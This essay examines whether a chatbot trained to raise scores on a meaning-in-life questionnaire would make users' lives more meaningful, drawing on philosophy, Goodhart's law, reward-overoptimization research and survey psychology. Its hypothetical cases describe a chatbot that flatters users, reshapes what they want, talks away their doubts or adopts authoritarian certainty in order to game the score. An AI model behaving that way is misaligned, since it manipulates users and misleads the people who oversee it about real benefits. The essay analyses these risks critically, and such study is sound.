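A chatbot could produce something similar on a small scale. If it praised a man's bad poems until he felt that he had found his calling, his presence score would rise because of a false belief. He wants the poems to be good, and merely thinking they were would not satisfy him. Many subjectivists could object to this too. On one common version of their view, life is meaningful when people achieve the goals they care about most, and this man has not. So the idea that felt meaning is enough is narrower than subjectivism, and a subjectivist can reject it without appealing to an outside standard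 of what is worthwhile.

Surveys support Nozick's prediction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84 percent of participants in one study and 71 percent in another preferred to stay in touch with reality. But in the first study, about a third of those who refused had ignored part of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Even a sincere preference for reality does not prove that reality is valuable in itself. The thought experiment also concerns well-being in general, so it cannot show what meaning in particular requires, but it gives some reason to doubt that feelings are all people want from their lives.

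A more moderate position is that felt meaning is valuable but differs from a meaningful life. Antti Kauppinen treats felt meaning as a key part of happiness. In *The Experience of Meaning* (2022), he distinguishes experiences of making sense, purpose and significance, much as psychologists do, and argues that the experience of significance consists mainly of pride and fulfilment. These feelings are pleasant, but pride is misplaced when a person has done nothing to be proud of. On this view, the gods made Sisyphus happier without making his life more meaningful. Similarly, a developer whose chatbot raised felt meaning could say that users were happier, but would need other evidence to say that their lives were more meaningful.

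### Why trust the respondents?

People know a great deal about their own lives that nobody else does. A woman who breeds orchids knows how it feels to wait three years for a flower and what she gave up to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several reasons for thinking that meaning depends on a person's own attitudes. A meaningful life seems to be one in which people are true to themselves, become absorbed in what they do, and have a reason to get out of bed in the morning. If breeding orchids gives her all of this, an objectivist who denies that it makes her life meaningful has to explain what standard it fails to meet.

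Wolf admits that she has no satisfactory account of objective value and calls the lack of one an unsolved problem. She does not think a community's approval can settle what is valuable, since if one person can be mistaken, so can five thousand. When critics ask who is to say which projects are worthwhile, she answers "no one in particular". She thinks everyone can join the discussion and should treat their conclusions as tentative.

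This works for a discussion, but an organization that wants to score lives has to write down a rule. Suppose a company adjusted its users' meaning scores, adding points for volunteering and subtracting them for evenings of computer games. The tastes of a few employees would then affect the scores of millions of people, including a housebound man whose closest friends are the people he plays with. Wolf would not support such a scheme, since she denies that the point of thinking about meaning is to rank lives. The best practical argument for relying on self-reports is the danger of paternalism, or overriding people's judgment for their own good, because a mistake in the company's rule would distort every score, while a respondent who misjudges her life distorts only her own.

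Subjectivists also have replies to the absurd cases that objectivists raise, such as a man who devotes his life to keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on his head. Some accept that his life could be meaningful. Others say meaning requires more than an ordinary want, such as a desire so central to who he is that it makes his life worth continuing. Evers (2017), in *Meaning in life and the metaphysics of value*, argues that cases like this do not show that meaning requires objective value. *Meaning in Life and Becoming More Fulfilled* argues that a life becomes meaningful for a person as they become more fulfilled, even through activities that have no objective value.

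The same paper argues that subjectivists can accept that people may be wrong about how meaningful their own lives are. Someone who answers a questionnaire after a good lunch may overrate how fulfilled he is. So even a subjectivist can reject some ways of raising a score.

### People who adjust to deprivation

The case for trusting respondents is weaker when whoever benefits from their answers has also shaped what they want. In Taylor's retelling of the myth, the gods satisfy Sisyphus "by making him want precisely what they inflict on him". Hardship can also lead people to want less, even if no one intends it. Philosophers and economists call the resulting desires adaptive preferences. A girl whose family keeps her out of school, for example, may stop wanting an education, take pride in running the household and honestly report that her life has a clear purpose. A government that relied on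 her score would see no reason to build her a school.

But adjusting can also be a sensible response to misfortune. A runner who loses the use of her legs may take up coaching and come to love it. Discounting her answers because she once wanted something else would be wrong and insulting. She and the girl might give identical answers. But the runner knew what she had lost and tried several other things before choosing coaching, while the girl never had a chance to find out what school was like. A subjectivist can account for this difference by asking what each would want if she knew her options. That leaves the judgment with the respondent, but no questionnaire can collect it, because the girl can't report what she would have wanted after an education she never had.

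Optimization could make such adjustment more common, because it is often easier to change what people want than to help them get it. Suppose many users of a coaching chatbot want to change careers. Practical help gets one in ten of them into new work and raises that person's presence score by one point, for an average gain of 0.1. Telling users that their present job is their true purpose raises the scores of half of them by 0.4, for an average gain of 0.2. Training on the average score would favour the second approach. Some of these users might be better off for making peace with their jobs, while others would have given up something they could have had, and the average score would not distinguish between the two groups.

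### What the score should be a target for

If felt meaning is enough, an accurate questionnaire is a suitable target, and the only remaining problems are with measurement. Subjectivists who think people must also achieve what they care about would want evidence from outside the questionnaire, such as whether the poems are any good by the poet's own standards. On Wolf's view, higher scores are good only if people are engaged in something worthwhile, so researchers would have to look at what users do with their time. On Stevenson's theory, they would need to find out whether users improved other people's lives, and the users' own feelings would matter only as far as they affected this.

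Turning any of these further requirements into a second score to maximize would be risky. Wolf doubts that it makes sense to want as much meaning as possible. She also argues that, paradoxically, people who want meaningful lives "cannot try too hard" to have them, because meaning comes from responding to things outside oneself. An app that asked its users every week how meaningful their lives were could distract them from the things that gave their lives meaning.

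A score can also change what people care about. C. Thi Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a couple, John and Shelley, who wore Fitbit step counters on holiday in Europe. They turned down the opera because it involved too few steps and cancelled dinners with friends when they had not reached their daily goal. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. Value capture happens when a person whose values are rich, subtle or still forming encounters a simplified, often numerical version of them and bases their decisions on that version instead.

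The American law school rankings are Nguyen's main example. Before *US News and World Report* began to publish them, students often chose a school by visiting, talking to people and working out what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Afterwards, most simply wanted to get into the "best" school. Nguyen does not count every use of a number as capture. A student who wants to work on immigration reform can use the rankings to find a school with enough influence, then weigh prestige against good training in activism. She is still guided by her own values, and she can ignore the rankings when they stop being useful. Nguyen also does not think that capture is always wrong, since many people buy a Fitbit because they want it to motivate them.

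Nguyen's main objection is that standardized values fit individuals badly. People improve their values by living with them and noticing how it goes. Nguyen felt misery and dread when trying to climb ever harder routes, but enjoyed climbing when looking for elegant routes and climbing them with control. Someone who takes a goal from an institution and never adjusts it doesn't benefit from this feedback. The argument does not depend on any activity being objectively better than another, so subjectivists have as much reason to worry as objectivists.

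A meaning questionnaire could capture people's values, as a step counter can, even though it leaves them to decide what their purpose is. A nurse and a poet can both agree that their lives have a clear purpose, but the presence items reward clarity over doubt, and doubt can be the kind of feedback that Nguyen thinks people need. A medical student who begins to wonder whether she wants to be a doctor may score lower during the months when she is thinking hardest about her life. If an app shows her the score each month, she may start to treat her doubts as a problem to get rid of, and a chatbot trained to raise the score would probably help her do it. She would still say that she wanted a meaningful life, but she would be relying on the app's score to judge whether she had one.

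## How optimization separates a questionnaire score from what it measures

Even if felt meaning is all that matters and the Meaning in Life Questionnaire (MLQ) measures it well, a company that trained a chatbot to raise MLQ scores could leave its users' lives feeling no more meaningful. Researchers in statistics and AI have worked out several ways this can happen, and their models give some idea of how much of a gain in scores would be real. The models show which quantities the result depends on, but nobody has measured those quantities, so the models cannot predict the result for a particular questionnaire.

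### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which often operate together.

Selecting for a high score also selects for luck, an effect called regressional Goodhart. Suppose a charity picks the ten volunteers with the highest presence scores to give talks about finding purpose. Some will have filled in the questionnaire on an unusually good day. If all ten answer it again a month later, their average will probably be lower.

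Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes scores into a range where the usual relationship between score and goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge might read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. In validation studies of the MLQ, people who marked "absolutely true" for every presence item had arrived at that answer through ordinary life. If a chatbot were trained for a year to raise MLQ scores, its users might give the same answers because it had talked them out of every doubt. The validation studies included few such people, if any, so the studies cannot show what these users' scores mean.

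Causal Goodhart happens when an intervention changes something other than what the score is meant to measure. A person's sense of meaning affects their answers partly through the story they tell about their life. If a chatbot gives every user the same uplifting story, their answers rise but depend less on how meaningful each user's life feels. The chatbot could also teach users that having plans for the weekend counts as a purpose, which changes only the score. Manheim and Garrabrant call this second case metric manipulation, and compare it to a teacher altering students' grades.

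In adversarial Goodhart, other people distort the measure to serve their own goals. In a well-known but possibly untrue story, the British in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. If a firm paid managers a bonus when their staff had high meaning scores, a manager might hand out the questionnaire right after an awards ceremony or hint at the answers she wanted.

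*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that regressional Goodhart does not seem to be what the original law was about. Keeping regressional Goodhart separate from the other types is useful in practice because selecting partly for luck does much less damage than they do.

### Why random error does little harm

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the effect of luck when true scores and random errors both follow a normal distribution:

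expected true score = average + r × (observed score − average)

Here r is the scale's reliability, the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true scores. Estimates of r from Cronbach's alpha go up to 0.86 for the presence scale. At that value, people selected for scoring 2 standard deviations above average have an expected true score 0.86 × 2 = 1.72 standard deviations above average, and luck accounts for only the remaining 0.28.

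The same proportion holds however high the researcher sets the cutoff, so a higher score always means a higher expected true score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in designing AI agents, calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, because anyone who knows the reliability can correct for luck in advance.

But a "true score" in this sense is only the average a person would give if they could answer the same questions many times, so it includes any bias that stays the same each time. If a man always rates his life a point too highly, the extra point is part of his true score. Alpha has the same limitation, because a habit of answering favourably raises the answers to all five presence items together and makes the scale look more consistent.

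Suppose that 60% of the variation in scores comes from differences in meaning, 26% from stable habits of favourable answering that are unrelated to meaning, and 14% from luck. Reliability would still be 0.86. But among people who scored 2 standard deviations above average, meaning would account for only 1.2 of those standard deviations on average.

### Real gains and moved answers

Picking out high scorers leaves people as they are, whereas a chatbot can change them. To model this, let

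score = T + B

where T is the meaning a person feels and B is whatever moves their answers without changing T, such as a good mood, a wish to look good or lowered standards. Suppose that raising T by an amount t costs at², and raising B by an amount u costs bu². The cost might be money, staff time or rounds of training. Squaring the amounts makes each further step harder than the one before.

An optimizer that wants to raise the score by g as cheaply as possible will minimize at² + bu² while keeping t + u = g. At the cheapest mix, a small further step must cost the same in either direction, because otherwise the optimizer could save by shifting effort to the cheaper one. This means that 2at = 2bu, and so the real share of the gain is

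t / g = b / (a + b)

If real meaning (T) and the shift in answers alone (B) are equally hard to raise, half of the gain in score is real. If B is nine times easier to raise, so that a = 9b, only 10 percent is real. With b = 1 and a = 9, the easiest way to gain one point is to raise T by 0.1 and B by 0.9, which takes 0.90 units of effort, compared with 1 for B alone and 9 for T alone. Some real help therefore reduces the total effort, and the company could truthfully point to some users whose lives had come to feel more meaningful.

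The result depends on how the effort needed to gain each point changes as the score rises. If each point took the same effort as the last, the optimizer would use only the easier method and might not raise T at all. But people may be willing to inflate their answers only so far. Once B reached that limit, any further gains would have to come from T, although many users might already be at the top of the scale by then.

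B is probably easier for a chatbot. The chatbot can put a user in a good mood within a minute, but a user who might find meaning in a choir has to join one and keep going for months. Experiments with mood, repeated questioning and incentives offer some evidence of how much easier B is.

Validation studies don't measure a or b. They show how much T and B vary among people whom nobody is trying to influence, but not how hard either would be to change. A scale could correlate at 0.9 with felt meaning among students, and a chatbot might still be able to change their answers a hundred times more easily than the meaning they feel. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks from AI, makes the general point that a proxy needs validation under the same pressures it will be used to guide.

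A developer could get closer to the answer by comparing versions of a chatbot. When the developer picks the best of many versions, the formula for luck applies again, but to variation among versions instead of among people. Suppose the versions' effects on B vary three times as widely as their effects on T, and both kinds of effect are normally distributed and unrelated. The variance, which is the square of the spread, is then nine times as large for B, so 10 percent of the winning version's expected advantage comes from T. To estimate these figures, the developer would need a held-out measure of meaning as well as the questionnaire.

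### When moving answers lowers meaning

Methods that raise questionnaire scores with little gain in meaning can also do harm. For example, a user who becomes convinced that a dull job is his true purpose may stop looking for work he would have loved.

Suppose that each point of B lowers T by k points, where k is between 0 and 1. The score then rises by t + (1 − k)u, while meaning changes by t − ku. Minimizing the same costs as before shows that meaning falls whenever

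k(1 − k) > b / a

If answers are nine times easier to move than meaning, meaning falls as the score rises for any k between about 0.13 and 0.87. At k = 0.5, a one-point rise in the score comes with a fall of almost 0.4 points in meaning. When k is above 0.87, moving answers adds so little to the score that most of the rise comes from raising T directly, which more than makes up for the harm. The worst cases are those in which the harm is real but the rise in B still outweighs it in the score. Stopping early would limit the damage but not prevent it, because meaning falls from the first step.

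### Experiments with reward models

Machine-learning researchers have measured a similar effect when training language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two replies a person would prefer, then train a chatbot to produce replies that the reward model rates highly. Gao and colleagues studied what happens when this goes too far. Asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had it label pairs of replies, then used the labels to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimized against a small model and checked the results with the large one.

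They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n replies and the reward model picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. The researchers measured how far behaviour had moved from its starting point with a statistic called KL divergence, and used its square root, d. The large model's score, R, followed these curves, in which α and β depend on the reward model:

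best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Both models' scores rose at first, but later the large model's score fell while the small model's kept rising, a pattern known as overoptimization. For best-of-n, the large model's score peaks at d = α/(2β). The researchers chose the curve for this score using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data reduced overoptimization. Penalizing the language model for moving away from its starting point worked much like stopping early, and did not improve the best result the language model could reach.

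A company that trained a chatbot on meaning scores would probably face this problem too. It could not give users a questionnaire after every reply, so it might train a reward model to predict their scores. The curves describe what happens when such predictions are imperfect. But Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. Even a reward model that predicted questionnaire answers perfectly would be predicting T + B.

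Later work has extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits newer methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much more data helps. With M comparisons between replies and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly in line with

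√min(log M, K)

The smaller of log M and K sets the limit. The researchers tested the data part of the rule with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted well. Under this rule, 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by only about 40 percent. Collecting more questionnaires would therefore be a slow way to make strong optimization safer, and it would not affect B.

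### Rare but very large errors

The largest errors can matter more than the average error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat a score as the sum of true quality and error. The error is heavy-tailed if extreme values are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. If the error is light-tailed and unrelated to quality, and quality has no upper limit, pushing the score up keeps raising quality. If the error is heavy-tailed, the highest scores may come almost entirely from huge errors. The score can then grow without limit while quality is no better than at the start.

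A score with a maximum cannot fail in this way. The average presence answer cannot exceed 7, so no single error can be enormous. This is an advantage of questionnaires, but it does not guarantee that T rises, since a user's score could rise from 5 to 7 entirely because of B.

Kwa and colleagues also warn that error and quality are probably related in practice. The reward models they tested seemed to be light-tailed, which should have prevented overoptimization if errors had been independent of quality. They suspect this dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall.

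Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study cases where the error in a score is related to the goal. If both follow a normal distribution and the goal varies more than the error, selecting for higher scores still raises the goal, even when the two are negatively related. But they also construct a heavy-tailed case in which the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is lowest, and selecting for ever higher scores drives the goal down to its minimum. Something similar could happen with a coaching chatbot if the users who relied most on its reassurance gave the most inflated answers and also had the emptiest lives. The version with the highest scores might then be the one that produced the most such users.

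### Can a proxy be completely safe?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if no change in behaviour that raises it can worsen performance on the true goal. Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A score that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because any change that raises it gains at least one clean room and loses at most the kitchen. If the score counts only the attic, the robot can raise it while leaving fewer rooms clean, by switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic alone.

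The MLQ's presence items cover two parts of meaning in life, understanding and purpose, but leave out a third, mattering. If people either fully had or fully lacked each part, and all three were equally important, raising an honest presence score could never reduce meaning overall. But all three come in degrees. A chatbot might make a user's purpose slightly clearer while convincing her that nobody else would understand it, and she could lose more in mattering than she gained in purpose.

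Skalse and colleagues prove a much more general result for systems that can choose their actions with any probabilities, and so have a continuous range of possible behaviours. Across that whole range, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviours exactly as the true goal does or, trivially, if one of the two treats all behaviours as equally good. The same is true when only high-scoring behaviours are considered. If the system has a fixed, finite list of behaviours, such as ten scripts written by therapists, other unhackable proxies always exist, though a given questionnaire may not be one of them.

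This is a very strict standard, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, because a proxy that could go wrong may never do so in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test. If a proxy correlates with the goal under ordinary behaviour, optimizing it counts as reward hacking only when the result is worse for the goal than ordinary behaviour was. By this definition, a coaching chatbot would be hacking the score if it raised the score while lowering meaning, but not if 10 percent of its gains were real, even though the company would then be greatly overstating its benefits.

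### When the system can change the person answering

Most of these models treat the goal as fixed. A chatbot trained to raise its users' meaning scores could change the standards by which they judge their lives, and they would then answer the questionnaire by those new standards.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, simulated a recommender system whose user comes to prefer whatever the system has already shown. They tried 100,000 settings of the system and scored each with a measure that underestimated how quickly the user's preferences would drift. The measure correlated at 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction, much more strongly than students' presence scores correlate with their friends' reports. But the setting with the highest measured score, 61,099, had an actual satisfaction of only 986, while the best setting reached 56,539.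 The simulation is very simple, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not treat it as compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that choosing the option with the highest score can produce a very bad result even when the measure correlates well with what it is meant to track.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) presents a general model of such cases. Standard reinforcement learning uses a fixed reward function, but in this model the reward also depends on the person's current state of mind, which the system's actions can change. For example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, so showing him one gives a reward of −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that gives +100. Over more than two steps, the system gets the highest total reward by converting him.

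They also prove a more general result for a person with two possible states of mind, whom the system can move from one to the other but not back. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than the best available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change. Planning over a shorter period can remove this incentive but create others. For example, clickbait brings reward immediately, and only a system that plans further ahead takes account of the trust it destroys.

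The underlying difficulty is deciding which version of the person should judge the result. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a flaw in each.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores any earlier objections |
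| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early views or make the person miserable later |
| Natural shifts reward | The person's as it would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people develop further |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how it develops | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at each moment, with no regard for later ones | Still rewards quick influence, such as clickbait |
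| Privileged reward | One standard that somebody considers correct | Somebody has to choose the standard |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every possible version of the person must find the system at least as good as inaction | May permit only inaction |

Training a coaching chatbot on a meaning questionnaire that users fill in after a year would be closest to final reward. A user who had come to accept a lonely life as her calling would give a high score, and the objections she would have made at the start would not count. Using her initial judgment also has drawbacks. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a user called Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot then encourages those patterns, even though he would later have questioned them.

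Avoiding all influence is not a good answer either, because people often go to a tutor or therapist to change. Carroll and colleagues note that two cases can have the same mathematical structure even though the influence seems sinister in one and welcome in the other. The runner who came to love coaching and the girl who stopped wanting an education could likewise have identical scores before and after, so a formula that uses only their scores would have to treat them alike.

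### When a score should survive

A meaning questionnaire is more likely to survive optimization if the optimization is weak. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable system will cause a catastrophe by maximizing an imperfect proxy, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. But it also proves that, however little of this information is available, a sufficiently limited system can use some proxy to improve on the present. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law. It does not establish that a meaning questionnaire is one of these proxies.

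Weak optimization helps most when the first gains are real. In the model with quadratic costs, 10 percent of any gain is real, whether the gain is small or large. But a new chatbot may have obvious faults, such as forgetting what users have told it about their plans, and fixing these could raise T at almost no cost. Once the easy improvements ran out, more of each gain would come from B. If B harmed T, meaning would then rise and later fall, as the scores did in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

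A score should also track meaning better under optimization if it is hard to distort. If moving answers takes nine times as much effort as raising meaning, 90 percent of the gain is real. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies. In the T + B model, if a company averages n measures that are equally easy to distort, but each has to be distorted in a different way, the real share becomes nb/(a + nb). When raising meaning takes nine times as much effort as moving answers, using two measures increases the real share from 10 to 18 percent, and using nine increases it to 50 percent. Two questionnaires with similar wording would hardly count as separate measures, because the same distortion could raise both scores.

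A score is safest when the optimizer can raise it only by raising T. No self-report is fully protected from a chatbot that talks to the person answering. Opinions from friends who have never used the chatbot would be harder, but not impossible, to distort. A town council that opens a library has much less opportunity to coach anyone's answers. If MLQ scores rose among people living near the library but not in similar towns without one, that would be better evidence of a real gain than the same rise among a chatbot's users.

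## How repeated asking, mood, treatment and stakes change people's answers

If people's answers can change easily while the meaning they feel stays the same, much of a rise in meaning scores may not be real. Psychologists have studied several things that change answers, including repeated questioning, mood, therapy and rewards for a high score. Some of their experiments used meaning scales. The others measured anxiety, life satisfaction, personality or school achievement, and their results apply to meaning scales only if people answer both kinds of question in similar ways. Researchers usually report effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals' scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

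### Asking the same questions again

A company that surveys its users every month has to allow for measurement reactivity, which occurs when measuring people changes their answers, feelings or behaviour. Ludwigs, Lucas and colleagues (2017), in *How Does More Attention to Subjective Well-Being Affect Subjective Well-Being?*, ran two studies of this with psychology students in Düsseldorf. All the students filled in the same well-being questionnaires three times in four weeks. For two of those weeks, one group also used a phone app to rate their happiness several times a day, reconstruct the previous day and see graphs of their answers. The first study compared 90 students who had Android phones with 39 who did not. The second randomly assigned 120 students to the groups.

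Neither study found a significant difference between the groups. The questionnaires included a flourishing scale that covers purpose, relationships, self-esteem and optimism. In the second study, its average rose from 5.63 to 5.67 among students with the app and from 5.62 to 5.65 among those without it. Satisfaction with ten areas of life, such as health, rose from 6.98 to 7.31 with the app and from 7.02 to 7.50 without it. A company that followed only the app's users would have seen satisfaction rise by a third of a point and might have credited the app.

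The studies were too small to rule out modest effects. Ludwigs and colleagues also excluded students whose life satisfaction had changed sharply, because other events might have caused the change. But this could have removed the people who reacted most strongly to the app.

The researchers had expected a benefit, although some earlier research suggested the opposite. In one experiment they describe, Jonathan Schooler and colleagues told some people to try to become as happy as possible while listening to unfamiliar music. These people ended up less happy than others who just listened. Iris Mauss and colleagues found that people who valued happiness more reported lower well-being when they had little stress in their lives. Wolf's remark that people can try too hard to have meaningful lives suggests that something similar might happen with meaning, but both of these studies were about happiness.

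Repeated questioning may also change how people use a scale. In *A Mixed-Method Investigation Into Measurement Reactivity to the Experience Sampling Method*, Eisele, Vachon and colleagues sent 151 students questions about their feelings three, six or nine times a day for two weeks. Over time, the students answered faster, varied their answers less and reported slightly less positive feeling. These changes were not consistently larger among students who were asked more often. All the students were questioned repeatedly, so some of the changes might have happened anyway.

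In interviews afterwards, 28 of 50 students described answering more out of habit. One student, who had always thought of themselves as a pessimist, noticed that they nearly always rated their happiness above 5 out of 7 and concluded that they did not feel down that often. Answering the questions seems to have changed the self-image behind this student's answers. A chatbot that reminded users of their high ratings could encourage the same change, whether or not the ratings were accurate to begin with.

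### Does the first answer run high?

People sometimes give higher ratings the first time they take a survey than they do later, an effect called initial elevation. Shrout, Stadler and colleagues (2018), in *Initial Elevation Bias in Subjective Reports*, demonstrated it in four field experiments. One followed American law graduates and their partners around the bar exam. Most couples began a daily diary five weeks before the exam, while others, chosen at random, first answered two weeks before, the day before or a week after. A week after the exam, when anxiety should have been low, graduates answering for the first time reported much more morning anxiety than those who had kept the diary all along (d = 0.84). Both groups were equally far from the exam, so the difference must have come from their experience with the survey.

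In that study, the median effect was 0.54 for negative feelings and physical symptoms but only 0.07 for positive feelings. A company that measured anxiety when users signed up and again a week later might therefore see a large improvement that its product did not cause. Shrout and colleagues do not know what causes the effect. The effect also appeared in another of their experiments, when students rated their roommates' distress, which counts against the idea that answering a survey simply calms people down.

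Later studies disagree about how common the effect is. *Bias in Self Reports* (2022), by Anvari, Efendić and colleagues, found it for negative experiences in online experiments with more than 5,000 people. *Routinely randomize potential sources of measurement reactivity* (2021), by Arslan, Reitz and colleagues, found almost no effect in a diary that 1,345 women kept for up to 70 days. Items such as "I felt lonely" appeared on randomly chosen days, and the women answered in much the same way whether or not they were seeing an item for the first time. Arslan and colleagues suggest that the effect may come from starting a new survey rather than from seeing a new question. The students in Eisele and colleagues' study showed no initial elevation either.

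Life satisfaction is more closely related to meaning than anxiety is, and the evidence on it depends on who answers. In *No Initial Elevation on Personality Self-Reports in an Online Convenience Sample*, Anvari, Arslan and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people to answer twice, two weeks apart, or only on the second occasion. Among the 3,329 people who took part on the second occasion, average satisfaction was 6.22 out of 10 for those answering for the first time and 6.23 for those answering again. Five personality traits showed no meaningful difference either. But these people had completed an average of 555 earlier studies on the same website, so hardly any were new to such questions.

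By contrast, Anvari and colleagues cite an analysis of long-running surveys of ordinary German and Swiss households, in which new recruits rated their life satisfaction between 0.16 and 0.64 points higher than people who had taken part before. If meaning scores follow the same pattern, a new user's first score will be too high, and the later drop could hide a real gain. None of these experiments used a meaning scale, but a developer could test for this drop by randomizing when users first receive the questionnaire, as Shrout and colleagues did.

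### Good moods and heroic stories

Mood experiments have used meaning scales directly. King, Hicks and colleagues (2006) asked 194 first-year students to read one of three stories and write about their reaction for three minutes. In the cheerful story, the reader reunites a lost child with her parents and is hailed as a hero. In the sad one, the reader runs a yellow light and kills a baby in a crash. The neutral story describes a student's plans for the day. The students then rated three statements from older meaning scales, including "My personal existence is very purposeful and meaningful".

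Before students rated meaning in life, half of them read a note explaining that moods can affect how people think about their lives and that the story might have influenced their own mood. The cheerful story raised meaning scores only among students who did not see this note. King and colleagues conclude that people use their mood as information about whether life is meaningful, but discount a good mood when they learn that it came from a story. If the good mood had helped students see more meaning in their lives, the note should have made no difference.

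The design is clever, but the evidence is fragile. The paper gives a p-value of 0.04 for the overall effect of mood, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance 4 percent of the time if mood had no effect. But the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07, which misses the usual cutoff of 0.05. The p-value for the crucial result, that the note changed the effect of mood, is just under the cutoff. In two other experiments in the same paper, the researchers failed to change the students' mood, in one case perhaps because the room had no air conditioning during a heat wave.

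In one of these experiments, 42 students looked at a screen that flashed words too briefly to read easily. Those shown words such as "jovial" and "elated" rated their lives as more meaningful (an average total of 14.3 out of 21) than those shown words such as "hubcap" (11.3), although the two groups' moods did not differ. The effect is large for such a slight cause and the sample was small, so the result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

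Hope seems to matter more than other pleasant feelings. *Hope as a Meaningful Emotion* (Edwards et al., 2025) reports six studies with 2,312 participants in total. In one that surveyed people five times, hope was the only positive emotion that predicted how meaningful they would later find their lives. A chatbot trained on meaning scores might therefore learn to sound hopeful more than to tell jokes. That could help a user with a realistic plan but harm one who should give up on an unrealistic plan.

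Some users may also be easier to influence through mood. Hicks et al. (2010) argue that people want to believe their lives are meaningful, so when something threatens that belief they look for support elsewhere. They predict that people who are thinking about loneliness rely more on their mood when judging how meaningful life is. If so, a cheerful conversation would raise a lonely user's score more than that of a user with many friends, and a company might take this as proof that its chatbot was helping the people who needed it most.

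### Meaning can rise while mood falls

A mood scale would not catch every distortion, because some influences raise meaning scores while making people feel worse. In *Exposure to authoritarian values leads to lower positive affect, higher negative affect* (2021), Womick, Eckelkamp and colleagues gave 1,053 American online workers several meaning scales, including the presence items of the MLQ, and a 14-item scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which includes a call for tough leaders who will "silence the troublemakers spreading bad ideas". The participants who answered the authoritarianism scale first, about half of the total, reported slightly more meaning than those who answered the meaning scales first (d = 0.15).

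An effect of that size is about 0.2 points on the 7-point presence scale. It is small, but it came from changing the order of questions in a two-minute survey. Participants did not have to agree with the authoritarian statements, and on average they mildly disagreed. This first experiment cannot show that authoritarian content caused the rise, because it did not compare the authoritarian statements with unrelated questions.

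Four further experiments, most of them much larger, addressed this problem by comparing the effects of different texts. In one, 1,904 people read either speeches by authoritarian leaders such as Adolf Hitler or other passages. Those who read the speeches felt worse than people who read a neutral passage, but rated their lives as more meaningful. In two others, with about 1,500 Americans each, egalitarian messages improved mood while authoritarian ones raised ratings of meaning. The remaining experiment, with 148 Canadians, showed the same pattern. The researchers had registered their predictions for the larger experiments in advance, which makes these among the best-supported results on what changes meaning scores.

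Womick and colleagues suggest that authoritarian messages appeal to people partly because they present the world as ordered and certain. A chatbot trained only to raise meaning scores could learn to speak with more certainty about how society should work and who belongs in it. Its users' scores might then rise even as the users became angrier. A company that also tracked mood would at least notice that something was wrong.

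### Effects that did not replicate

Later evidence has not supported other ways of changing meaning scores. Heintzelman, Trent and King (2013), in *Encounters With Objective Coherence and the Experience of Meaning in Life*, showed people photographs of trees in different seasons. Those who saw them in a regular pattern reported more meaning in life than those who saw them in random order. A second pair of experiments, using groups of words that did or did not share a hidden link, gave similar results.

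Ratner, Burrow and Thoemmes (2016), in *The effects of exposure to objective coherence on perceived meaning in life*, repeated two of the four experiments with the original materials. The first team had found effects of 0.37 with 137 people and 0.44 with 169. Ratner and colleagues tested 482 and 294 people and found no effect in any test. They had also found no effect in three earlier attempts with the tree photographs, which used small variations. The larger samples in the two repeats would very probably have detected effects close to the original size.

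An experiment has also raised people's search-for-meaning scores, by having them think about entering a new decade of life. Kim, Seto and colleagues (2019) re-examined it in *Thinking about a new decade in life increases personal self reflection* and knew of no other published experiment that had changed these scores. They interpret the effect more broadly, as an increase in self-reflection.

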